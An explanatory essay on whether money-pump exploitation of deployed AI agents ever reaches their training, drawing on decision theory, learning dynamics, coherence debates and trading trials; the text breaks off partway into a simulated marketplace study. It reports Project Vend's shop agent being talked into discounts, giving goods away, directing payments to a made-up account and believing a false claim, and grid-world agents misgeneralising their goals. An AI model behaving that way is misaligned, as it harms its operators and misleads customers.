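# Whether exploitation of AI systems after deployment reaches their training

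## Inconsistent preferences, exploitation and what training can see

In decision theory, exploitation means leading an agent to a sure loss through a series of choices, each of which it accepts. An agent with inconsistent preferences is open to exploitation, and decision theorists have argued since the 1950s that this vulnerability shows such preferences to be irrational. Some writers on artificial intelligence have extended the argument to predict that capable AI systems will end up with consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones lead to losses.

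Current AI systems get most of their behaviour from training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce a measured error. A loss from exploitation can shape the weights only if it affects that measurement. Many such losses would first occur in deployment, after release, when users, markets and other AI agents deal with the system. Exploitation's effect on a released system's consistency therefore depends on whether those losses are ever fed back into training.

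### A money pump, with numbers

Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Transitivity is an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard formal account of rational choice. In this theory, an agent values an uncertain prospect by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The other usual axioms are completeness (for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent), independence (mixing the same third possibility into two options doesn't change which one the agent prefers) and continuity (roughly, no outcome is so good or bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else). Preferences that meet these axioms are called coherent.

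Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utilities fit these preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A. People can easily form such preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Jay, who is choosing among a stimulating job with low pay, a fairly stimulating job with decent pay, and a dull job with very good pay. He chooses the more stimulating of two jobs when the pay gap is modest, but the gap between the first and third jobs is large, so he chooses the third over the first.

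The same entry gives an example of how a trader can exploit such a cycle. Alex has the preferences above over three types of computer, and he would pay a dollar to act on each one. He owns a type C computer and has 100 dollars. The trader offers him B in return for C and a dollar, and he accepts. He then trades B and a dollar for A, and A and a dollar for C. He now has the type of computer he started with and 97 dollars. This is a money pump, and the trader can repeat it immediately. Thirty-three rounds would take 99 of the 100 dollars, if Alex remained willing to pay a dollar per trade as his money ran out.

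Alex is short-sighted here because he judges every offer as if it were the last. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends arguments of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), grants that foresight defeats the simple pump. In his version, the agent starts with A and knows that the trader will offer C for A, then B for C, then A for B plus a fee. The agent reasons backwards from the last trade, which it would accept because it prefers A minus the fee to B. Taking the second trade would therefore leave it with A minus the fee, and it would rather keep C. So it makes the first trade, refuses the second, and pays nothing.

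Gustafsson then rearranges the offers. The agent again holds A, and the trader first asks for a fee to leave it with A. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer B for A, and if it refuses that, C for A. At the last step the agent would take C. At the middle step it would therefore be choosing, in effect, between B and C, and it would take B. The opening choice is then between B and A minus the fee. The agent prefers A minus the fee, so it pays, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Better planning therefore does not always protect an agent with cyclic preferences from exploitation, though how much such arguments imply about advanced AI remains in dispute.

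An agent can also end up worse off without a trader exploiting it. The encyclopedia entry describes Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for 10,000 dollars, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step looks worth taking. The top settings are excruciating, and he would give up all the money to return to zero. A search for suspicious counterparties would find nothing, because nobody set out to cheat him.

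### Losses that coherent agents suffer too

Alex can still lose money even if his preferences are consistent, with A above B and B above C. A seller can tell him that a broken computer works, or a better-informed trader can sell him a computer the day before its price halves. A robber can demand his wallet, and he will hand it over because he coherently prefers his life to his cash. Gustafsson's definition of exploitation excludes cases where the exploiter relies on knowledge that the agent lacks, since losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality.

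An agent's loss is exploitation in the strict sense if making its preferences consistent would prevent the loss while the facts, the offers and everyone's knowledge stayed the same. A loss that would remain came from deception, pressure or poorer information. This test is harder to apply to a language model, because its choice between two options may change with the wording of the offer. If the new wording contains a falsehood, the model has lost through deception. The inconsistency is in the model if its choice flips when the same facts are stated in a different order.

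The distinction matters for training because the remedies differ. Teaching a shopping agent to check sellers' claims doesn't remove a cycle in its preferences, and an agent with consistent preferences can still be fooled by a forged invoice. Records of AI agents losing their users' money will probably include both kinds of loss, and the total lost doesn't show how much came from each.

Vulnerability is also different from loss. This is clearest for beliefs, where the counterpart of a money pump is a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however events turn out. Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6. It then considers 60 cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar on rain, and the same price fair for a bet that pays a dollar on no rain. If it buys both, it pays $1.20 and collects $1. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's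 *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, the loss is sure only if the two sides actually place and settle the bets. The agent may never meet a bookmaker who exploits it, or it may decline to bet. If a bookmaker instead bought both bets from the agent at those prices, the agent would be sure to gain 20 cents. Incoherence is therefore a disposition that may never produce a loss in the episodes that training responds to.

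### What counts in the training loss

Write w for a model's weights and x for an episode, such as one conversation or one run of an agent at a task. Let loss(w, x) be a number that scores how badly a model with those weights does on that episode. Training looks for weights that make the average small:

L(w) = E[loss(w, x)], with x drawn from the training distribution.

E is the expected value, an average that weights each episode by how often the training distribution produces it. In practice, a developer averages over a finite dataset. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls this average the empirical risk and distinguishes it from the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population of data. The developer cares about the risk but can directly reduce only the empirical risk.

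"Loss" has two meanings here. Alex's loss is 3 dollars, while the training loss is a score that goes up when he loses the money only if somebody has designed it to. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for what it does, the designer decides whether losing the money lowers the reward.

The usual way to reduce L is to move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest:

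new w = w − η Σ p(x) ∇loss(w, x).

The sum runs over all episodes, p(x) is the share of episode x in the training distribution, η is the step size, and ∇loss(w, x) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on x rises fastest. Let x* be an episode in which a trader pumps the agent. If x* lies outside the training distribution, p(x*) is 0, its term is also 0, and the update is the same whether the trader took 3 dollars or 3 million. Even if x* is in the dataset, it may have little influence. If it is one episode in a million and has a loss of 3, it adds 0.000003 to the average loss.

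Behaviour on x* can change all the same, because the model uses the same weights there as everywhere else. After one small step on a training episode x, the loss on x* changes by approximately

−η ∇loss(w, x*) · ∇loss(w, x).

The dot is the inner product. It is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and then a step that improves x also improves x*. If the gradients are at right angles, x* doesn't change, and if they point in opposing directions, x* gets worse. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, derives the same kind of one-step formula and traces how one sample influences another through the shared parameters.

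Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits this influence into three factors: the similarity of the two examples as the network processes them, a normalisation term, and the prediction gap, which is the difference between what the model currently predicts on the training example and what it should predict. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this decomposition to language models that refuse harmless requests, and restricts it to the first token (word or word fragment) of the reply, because each later token depends on the ones before it. In Ren's account, the prediction gap drives the influence, so a training example the model already handles well has little effect on x*, however similar the two are. A model can therefore do well on every trade in its training data and still have a preference cycle elsewhere, because the data now has almost no effect on that cycle.

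*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two settings of a model's weights can both score well on the training data but behave differently outside it. Which one a developer gets depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance, including the random starting weights. In one experiment, an agent in a small grid world earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields gave protection but no points. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and was tested on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes it often destroyed every monster, then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. The experiment shows a flaw that did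 not lower the agent's score in training, appeared once conditions changed, and was fixed by adding the missing conditions to the training data. It is not evidence about money pumps themselves, because the shield collector's preferences were not cyclic. Whether correcting one exploited trade would also fix similar ones is a separate empirical question.

### How a released model's weights can change

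Developers normally release a model with its weights fixed. The model can still adapt within a conversation, because the earlier exchanges are part of its input. An agent whose input includes its last three trades has the information to notice that it is back where it started.

The model may not use that information. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and accumulated penalties, although it could observe its past rewards. Even if a model with fixed weights does work something out during one conversation, its weights are the same at the start of the next.

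Events in deployment can have a lasting effect on the weights only if a feedback loop later brings them into training. There are three main such routes.

Online reinforcement learning is the most direct route from deployment to training. The developer computes rewards from the model's live interactions with users and updates the weights repeatedly, so the training data comes from deployment. Even then, the correction comes after the damage. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent that never stopped learning earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. It became good at chopping, cleared the trees in most copies of the environment, and went through a long period of almost no reward before it learned to leave enough trees. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

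Preference data is less direct. People choose between responses or rate them, and the developer trains the model on their judgments, often through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the judgments and then scores new responses. Each judgment is about a response, and the person giving it may never learn what happened to the user's bank balance afterwards.

Developers retrain a model in batches, producing a new version from an enlarged or corrected dataset at intervals of weeks or months. They can add records of episodes in which the model was exploited, or write new examples based on them, but only if somebody knows there was a problem.

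If a deployed shopping agent goes around the cycle once and costs its user 3 dollars, that episode has to go through six steps to change a released model by any of these routes.

1. The loss occurs. Someone, or some run of ordinary offers, has to present the right trades in the right order, and the agent has to accept them.
2. Some system records it. If the three trades took place in three conversations with three sellers, each log holds one reasonable purchase, and only a record that joins them contains the round trip.
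3. A person or a program recognises it as a loss. This is harder than it sounds, because a user who buys a computer back may simply have had a change of mind. Gustafsson notes that if one may describe outcomes as finely as one likes, any sequence of choices at all can pass as rational.
4. The developer may use the record for training, given its contracts, the law and the user's own settings.
5. The record becomes a penalty: a low reward, the losing place in a comparison, or an example with the right answer written in. If the developer adds the transcript as text to imitate, training makes the bad trades more likely.
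6. The correction survives into a released version, through whatever further training and testing the developer does before shipping.

Each link depends on the ones before it, so their chances multiply. If every link held half the time (an invented figure), one exploited episode in 64 would pass all six. For a common exploit that could be enough, since a developer that recognises a single case can write a thousand variations on it. A rare exploit might never pass all six. A developer can also skip most of the chain by having its own testers run the money pump before release and penalising the agent for accepting, which puts the episode into the training distribution from the start. Inconsistencies that nobody thought to test can still reach training only through all six links.

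## Three views on whether exploitation makes AI systems coherent

If a loss in deployment has to pass all six links before it changes a model's weights, a released system could stay vulnerable to the same money pump for a long time. Writers on AI disagree about how much that matters. Some expect capable systems to become coherent anyway, because training on hard tasks removes wasteful behaviour, much of it before release. Others expect developers to correct only the inconsistencies that somebody is likely to exploit. Others doubt that even common mistakes lead to changes in the weights, because laboratories discard most of the information from deployment.

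### The pressure adds up

People have predicted since at least 2007 that capable AI will be coherent. The simplest version of the prediction is that a highly capable agent won't let anyone lead it into a sure loss, and will therefore behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

This leaves out how an inconsistent system would become consistent. Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who debated the dangers of advanced AI online in September 2021, came to that question late in their second conversation. Yudkowsky had claimed that a system optimised for difficult enough tasks has to stop working against itself, and Ngo asked him what he meant. In Yudkowsky's example, somebody trades five apples for an item on Monday, exchanges the item for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. They end up an apple short, even though each trade may have looked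 fine. At the same rates, a hundred apples shrink to 80 after one round and to about 11 after ten.

The agent trades each apple for 2/5 of an orange and each orange for 2 apples, so a round trip leaves it with 2/5 × 2 = 4/5 of the apples it started with. An agent breaks even on a loop of trades if the rates it accepts around the loop multiply to 1. If this holds for every possible loop, each good can be given a single value so that every rate is the ratio of two values. An apple can be given the value 1, and any other good the number of apples it trades for. A training process that penalised every wasteful loop would therefore produce an agent that trades as if it had a table of values, even though nobody had written one.

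Yudkowsky called whatever does the penalising the outer optimizer. It shapes a system from outside, as gradient descent shapes a neural network and natural selection shapes an animal. He compared the result to arithmetic. Someone who correctly follows a local rule at each step of a long calculation ends up with a true statement about numbers, without checking each line against all the numbers there are. In the same way, he argued, training can make a system's many small parts consistent with one another, so that the whole imperfectly resembles an agent with a utility function.

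He also said that this mechanism applies only to the parts of a system that a failure adjusts. In his example, when a cat fails to catch a mouse, small adjustments may follow all over its brain, and the adjusted parts later work together toward catching mice, even if no part of the brain is visibly searching for a way to do it. This condition excludes a money pump that costs a user three dollars and changes no weights.

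Yudkowsky nevertheless expected coherence to spread. Hard problems break into many subproblems, and an easy way to solve them all is to use patterns that fit together and carry over from one to the next. He compared this to an optimiser that produces a good driver of red cars and, in doing so, a good driver of blue ones. On this account, a system could become resistant to money pumps without ever meeting one. Before release, training on long projects and large programs would penalise it often enough for undoing its own work, and the consistency it learned would extend to trades it had never seen.

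Ngo asked why strong general searchers should be more common than other kinds of system among those that score well on a training loss. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on how hard the process optimises, and doubted that more training of larger models like GPT-3, then a leading language model, would be enough. Ngo objected more broadly that Yudkowsky deferred too much to one very abstract idea. Neither offered a measurement of how coherent trained systems become, so the debate describes a mechanism but not how fast it works.

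*Agency and Coherence*, a short post that its author presents as speculation, starts from the apples and oranges example and adds other agents. It describes a population of replicators with random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another with some probability. Some replicators cycle through the same situations. Others take a wasteful route to a state, using two steps that each work half the time when one such step would have been enough. Replicators whose reflexes never undo earlier work reach a given state more often, and if that state helps them reproduce, selection favours them.

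The pressure toward coherence rises once coherent agents exist. In a lifeless environment, traps occur at random, so an inconsistent replicator is harmed only when it stumbles into one. A coherent agent seeks out inconsistent ones because they are a resource. The post contrasts this with machine learning, where developers usually train a model alone. Training typically treats the environment as unaffected by the model's behaviour and other agents as things to predict, so no opponent hunts for the model's inconsistencies. The post argues that even this weaker pressure adds up with enough training.

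The comparison with replicators has a weakness when applied to released models. An exploited replicator leaves fewer copies, so selection acts on it at once, but an exploited model keeps serving as many users as before unless its developer notices or its customers leave. The strongest pressure the post describes, from agents that seek out inconsistent ones, would come mostly after release, when the weights have stopped changing.

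A commenter under the post worked out when coherence is worth the extra time it takes. Suppose a coherent agent needs one unit of time per step, while a sloppier agent needs 0.99 but goes wrong on 1% of its steps. The commenter calculated that the sloppier agent wins on average in searches up to 68 steps deep. This matches the greatest depth at which its chance of making no errors, 0.99 to the power 68, is above one half. The commenter granted that the calculation fails once a coherent agent can exploit the sloppy one, but such an agent has to evolve first. If training works like this race, its pressure toward coherence is weak on short tasks and grows with their length.

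The AI researcher Rohin Shah has objected that coherence predicts nothing, since any behaviour can count as rational if outcomes are described finely enough. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump if they wanted a few days in Paris. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) accepts this logical point but replies that coherence arguments don't need to rule out any behaviour, as long as they make some behaviours more likely than others.

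She adds that an agent can look coherent from outside without being so. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, or $52 a year more than before the upgrade, for less than the first membership offered. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it really wants the user to have a gym, a better gym, and money, and weighs these wants differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change by its own standards, and the user and the developer also have reason to want it to change.

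Grace lists three ways such reasons could take effect. The agent may reform its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it may make it more coherent, or coherent agents may outcompete the others. Only reform by developers has to go through training. An agent that noticed its gym mistake could write itself a rule in its notes, and a firm whose customers complained could switch to a rival's assistant. Either change would make trade more coherent without changing the original model's weights, but somebody would still have to notice the waste.

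Grace says nobody knows how strong these forces are. After hundreds of thousands of years, many people still make inconsistent choices between the lotteries in the Allais paradox, violating the independence axiom. She warns against reading too much into this, since computers have quickly learned things that took human evolution and culture a very long time.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page that Grace wrote two weeks later, says that to reform itself, an agent has to detect the inconsistency, face a realistic enough chance of loss to give it priority, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. It might instead conclude that losing money must be good, since it liked the exchanges that led there. A deployed model with fixed weights cannot alter its own preferences. Its developer can alter them,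 but first has to detect the problem and care about it. The page says that, for all anyone knows, the pressure toward coherence acts "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Without an estimate of the pressure's strength, nobody can say whether it would remove a given inconsistency in a year or in a century.

### Training corrects only likely exploits

On a more modest view, optimisation works against waste only where the waste is worth removing. This view starts from the observation that the mathematics requires less of agents than people often suppose. Writers on AI safety have long cited "coherence theorems" as showing that any agent is exposed to losses unless it maximises expected utility, but most of these theorems do not involve losses. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences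 satisfy the four axioms. Leonard Savage's theorem is similar but also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Only money-pump arguments connect inconsistent preferences with sure losses, and they rest on assumptions about how the agent chooses. For example, an agent holding a theatre ticket and a dollar might have no preference between the pair and a restaurant voucher, nor between the voucher and the ticket alone. Its preferences have a gap, which violates completeness. If it were instead indifferent between the voucher and the ticket, it would prefer the ticket plus a dollar to the voucher. A trader could swap the ticket and dollar for the voucher,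 then the voucher for the ticket alone, leaving the agent a dollar poorer.

The agent's preferences don't force it to accept both trades, however. It can follow a rule of never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the ticket with the dollar, it would then refuse the ticket without the dollar. The rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as they contain no cycles and it knows what offers are coming. It would not help the computer buyer Alex, whose preferences are cyclic, because whatever he holds, he prefers something else on offer. The rule also requires a record of past offers. A model that starts each conversation afresh can't apply it across conversations, but its developer could supply a memory without changing the weights.

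Continuity is even harder to defend by arguing that agents who violate it will lose money. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. This looks foolish, but the agent gets a real reduction in risk for its penny, so it isn't guaranteed to lose.

Even where a true money pump exists, strong competition doesn't always remove the inconsistency. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so in principle an outsider could keep charging it a fee to switch from one plan to the next. Boards still vote this way under severe commercial pressure, so either such exploitation costs them little or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the loss. Democracies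 that change governments can be just as inconsistent and still survive.

The comparison with boards is loose, since no process adjusts directors' preferences a little after every bad decision, the way gradient descent adjusts a network. Still, it counts against the assumption that competition alone removes preference cycles.

Greater intelligence may even make agents less coherent. Humans violate the axioms in several ways, while many other animals come close to satisfying them. One explanation is that a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. An agent that distinguishes 10 options has 120 sets of three in which its preferences could form a cycle, and an agent that distinguishes 100 has 161,700.

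An agent gains nothing from being immune to a money pump that nobody runs. A trader can run one only if they know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods. For example, a cycle in an agent's preferences involving a rare mineral is harmless until someone who knows about the cycle has the mineral to sell. Coherence also would not protect the agent from deception or threats.

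Coherence also has drawbacks. The effort of achieving it could instead go into teaching the agent how financial markets work, which would protect it from other losses. Any real system also has to approximate, because an agent that describes the world by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states to weigh, and each further fact doubles the number. Removing a cycle also means that someone must give up a preference. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and removes the cycle in its successor by making it prefer A to C. The successor will pay to have A instead of C, which its designer regards as paying for the worse option. A developer who trains a cycle out of a shopping agent makes a similar choice for its users, some of whom may really want C.

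The prediction that survives is that optimisation pushes systems toward coherence mainly in situations they are likely to meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. As a rough rule, correcting an inconsistency pays if

n × d > c,

where n is the number of times that someone will exploit it, d is the average loss, and c is the cost of the correction, including any harm to the system's other behaviour. To take invented figures, a three-dollar pump that runs 200,000 times costs users $600,000 and is worth an engineer's month. If it runs ten times, it costs $30, and nobody will bother. Development on these lines would produce patches, meaning corrections that each remove one exploited behaviour and leave related ones in place.

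The result then depends on n, and so on who is looking for inconsistencies. Most textbook money pumps are contrived, and ordinary life seldom presents the right offers in the right order by chance. Traders in financial markets and people negotiating with an advanced AI might exploit it. But a system could learn to protect itself in markets without protecting its other preferences in the same way.

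*Agency and Coherence* gives the best reply, which is that exploiters who search can make a rare trap common. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a trader who discovers a cycle in one copy of a popular shopping agent can offer the same three trades to all of them. An exploit could go from ten cases to 200,000 in a week, and would then be worth correcting. This brings the two positions closer together, because if many capable exploiters are active, the likely exploits include most of the possible ones.

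It also makes coherence relative to whoever is doing the exploiting. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker cites theorems that imply a system acts like an agent if you can't pump resources out of it. The other wants to qualify this to "agent-like with respect to you". Logical induction, a theory of reasoning about mathematical claims with limited computing power, defines good reasoning in a similar way. A reasoner meets the standard if no trader from a specified class of computer programs can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited amount.

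People who expect coherence often accept a relative version of it. They predict that advanced systems will be too coherent for humans to count on inconsistencies to shut them down, and Yudkowsky described a superintelligence as efficient "relative to you, or to me". But a system that no human could exploit would have no exploitation losses in its dealings with humans, so those dealings would provide no more examples for training to correct. Its remaining inconsistencies would stay until a more capable opponent found them.

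Some defenders apply the claim to the process around the model instead of the model itself. A shopping agent with cyclic preferences may run inside a program that blocks repeat purchases, so the service as a whole can't complete the cycle. That gives users what they need but doesn't make the model coherent, and the cycle may return when another firm uses the model without the program.

### Lessons from deployment rarely reach the weights

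A developer can decide whether an exploit is worth correcting only if it learns of the exploit and can train on it. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that laboratories waste most of the information they could get from deployment. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to running models for users, and says that this work does almost nothing to improve the models. Yet only deployment reveals what happens inside the organisations that use a model, what they use it for, and what mistakes it tends to make there. He likens current models to a brilliant graduate student who gets many case studies but never an internship.

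Patel writes about skill at work and does not discuss inconsistent preferences. His argument still applies to them because an unforeseen exploit is one of the mistakes that appear only in deployment.

The waste would matter less if models learned quickly from a few examples. Patel describes them as extremely inefficient learners during training, and the optimists, as he presents their case, concede a million-to-one gap with humans. Laboratories get around this through repetition. For a coding task, they can copy a software project into a thousand identical containers, have a thousand agents attempt the same missing feature, check which attempts worked, and reinforce those.

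Patel calls a domain "grindable" if it allows this, which requires both a clear test of success and many parallel attempts from the same starting point. He uses the second requirement to explain why models have improved more slowly at operating ordinary software than at writing code. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item, but a thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's checkout because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of common applications, though for now that takes a lot of labour. They can't build a copy for starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result may take months or years to appear, and nobody can replay events a thousand times with small changes to find out which action made the difference.

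Much ordinary work has this form on a smaller scale. A biologist has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a particular type of cell or only looks like one, and a laboratory could easily train a model to make that judgment. But a job involves many such judgments, each specific to its workplace, and someone would have to build the training for each. Exploits could be just as numerous and specific.

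Money pumps vary widely in how grindable they are. The cycle of three computers is highly grindable because a developer needs only three offers, a price, and a count of the dollars at the end. An agent that drifts from supplier to supplier over a year, paying a little each time and ending with its original contract, is more like Patel's court case. Its developer would have one example, learn of the loss late, and be unable to rerun the year to see which decision caused it. Patel's argument is therefore strong for slow or unfamiliar exploits and weak for those a developer can describe in advance. Once developers understand the year of drifting, they can simulate that too.

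Patel also describes the opposing bet, which he says the laboratories are currently making. They train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated environments, expecting this to produce general problem-solving skill. Inefficient training would then hardly matter, because a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Success would depend on how well the model learns within a session. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become useful, and a model that could hold those six months of experience in its context, the material it can take into account at one time, might not need new weights.

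This would mean that an agent with the year's contracts in its context could protect its user from exploitation without any change to its weights. The underlying inconsistency would remain, and the next user's agent could still be exploited if it lacked that history.

Patel gives several reasons for doubt. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told him that a model may perform worse if developers train it on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into it. He also thinks a context can't keep growing as a model learns from more users. People compress what they learn, which he believes helps them generalise, whereas a model's context preserves its contents almost word for word. Anything a model works out in its context is lost unless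 it gets into the weights.

He says that how far training on checkable tasks generalises is an open empirical question, and the answer matters for money pumps too. If such training generalises very well, consistency learned on simulated tasks may extend to unfamiliar trades, much as Yudkowsky expects.

*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to an earlier essay by Patel, argues that stored memories, small trainable additions to the weights and occasional retraining of the whole model can do part of what he wants. The post also illustrates the limits of stored notes by comparing them to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and handing written instructions to the next student. A note that warns an agent about circular trades might work better, since spotting a round trip takes less practice than playing an instrument, but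 it would help only if the agent recognised its current trade as the kind the note described.

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, questions whether the inefficiency will last. Forethought agrees that today's algorithms need huge amounts of data, perhaps millions of recorded attempts for every job, but it expects AI systems to become very good at AI research inside data centres and to invent algorithms that learn from far fewer examples. With such algorithms, a single recorded money pump might be enough to correct a cycle. But the record would still have to exist and reach the developer, and better algorithms don't change what customers permit or what a log leaves out.

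### Where the views part

The disagreement depends on six questions, most of them factual. They cover the steps from a loss in deployment to a lasting change in the weights.

1. Do deployed AI agents lose through inconsistent preferences? Someone who expects training on hard tasks to make systems coherent should predict few such losses, and fewer in more capable models. Frequent losses in unusual trades, combined with few in ordinary ones, would fit the view that developers correct only likely exploits.

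2. Which records of these losses may developers use for training? A loss in a customer's private system may be as good as invisible to the developer, however often it happens. Patel's complaint about waste assumes that laboratories could use much of what deployment reveals, and privacy promises or contracts may forbid it.

3. What do user ratings and preference comparisons reward? If users reward politeness or quick agreement, feedback may reach the weights in quantity and leave the cycle alone, or even strengthen it.

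4. How fast does reinforcement learning on live users work? An exploiter who can reach every copy of a model may do most of the damage within days. Pressure that adds up over years would still make later models more coherent, but it would come too late for the people who lost money to this one.

5. Does correcting one exploit protect against the next? Yudkowsky's comparison of red and blue cars implies that it should. If each correction instead works as a patch, a developer could fix thousands of exploits and leave the system open to a new trader with a slightly different offer.

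6. Would continual learning change the answer? A system that went on learning during deployment would remove the gap that Patel complains of, and could feel the pressure from exploiters that *Agency and Coherence* describes. It would also be learning from whoever dealt with it, including people who wanted to teach it to accept bad trades.

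## Do deployed AI agents lose through inconsistent preferences?

AI agents do lose money when they trade, but in three trials whose organisers published detailed results, the causes were mostly excessive generosity, poor information, weak bargaining and hasty buying. None of the organisers reports an agent making a cycle of trades that left it with the same goods and less money. Tests that ask models to choose between options do find cyclic preferences, but those tests involved no trading, so nobody lost money.

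### A shop that gave things away

The longest record, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let an AI agent run the shop, which consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was told to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic staff, over Slack.

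Claudius lost money in several ways. Customers talked it into handing out discount codes, and others used those discounts to bargain down prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for metal cubes without doing research and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

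An agent with consistent preferences would also have sold the cubes at a loss if it hadn't checked what they cost, so those sales weren't exploitation in the strict sense. The discounts are harder to classify. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. An agent that cared more about pleasing customers than about profit could give away the same cube every time and lose its operator money while still acting consistently on its own preferences.

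In one episode that comes closer, an employee asked why the shop offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Its policy had changed twice while the customers and the facts stayed the same. A trader could profit from such swings by buying on a generous day and selling back on a strict one, but the shop's customers got cheap goods and never sold them back. The discounts may also have returned because of poor memory, since Claudius relied on its own notes for anything too old to fit in its context.

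According to the second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the organisers then moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote the instructions, and added a customer database, better web search and a display of what each item had cost. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. The newer models had different weights, but Anthropic did not train a model to run a shop. In its account of the first phase, it had suggested reinforcement learning that rewards sound business decisions as a longer-term possibility.

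Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The organisers had also installed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's manager. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. If Cash was refusing small discounts and then refunding the whole price to similar customers, it was valuing money inconsistently. But some refunds may have been for genuine complaints, and the totals don't show how many.

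Staff kept looking for weaknesses. One employee proposed a contract that fixed the January price of 400 pounds of onions at 65 cents a pound. The shop would pay the difference if the market price rose and collect it if the price fell. The agents' research had found prices between 50 and 80 cents, so $60 would change hands at either end of that range. By the agents' estimate, this was roughly a fair bet. But a 1958 American law bans onion futures, and the agents cancelled the deal when another employee mentioned it.

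Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price, which would have lost money in a single sale because of bad pricing. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the manager. Claudius believed the claim, and the confusion ended with it announcing that a member of staff was the new chief executive. Claudius was deceived, and consistent preferences would not have prevented that.

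### Agents trading with agents

Anthropic's staff were unusually mischievous customers. In a simulated market, researchers can control what the sellers do. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built one in which assistant agents shopped for customers and service agents answered for restaurants or contractors. All the customers and businesses were invented, 100 and 300 of them in the larger version. A customer's gain from a purchase was

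gain = value × fit − price,

where fit was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the requested items. A customer who paid the average price for the right order therefore gained as much as they had spent, while one whose restaurant lacked a required amenity, such as outdoor seating, lost the whole price.

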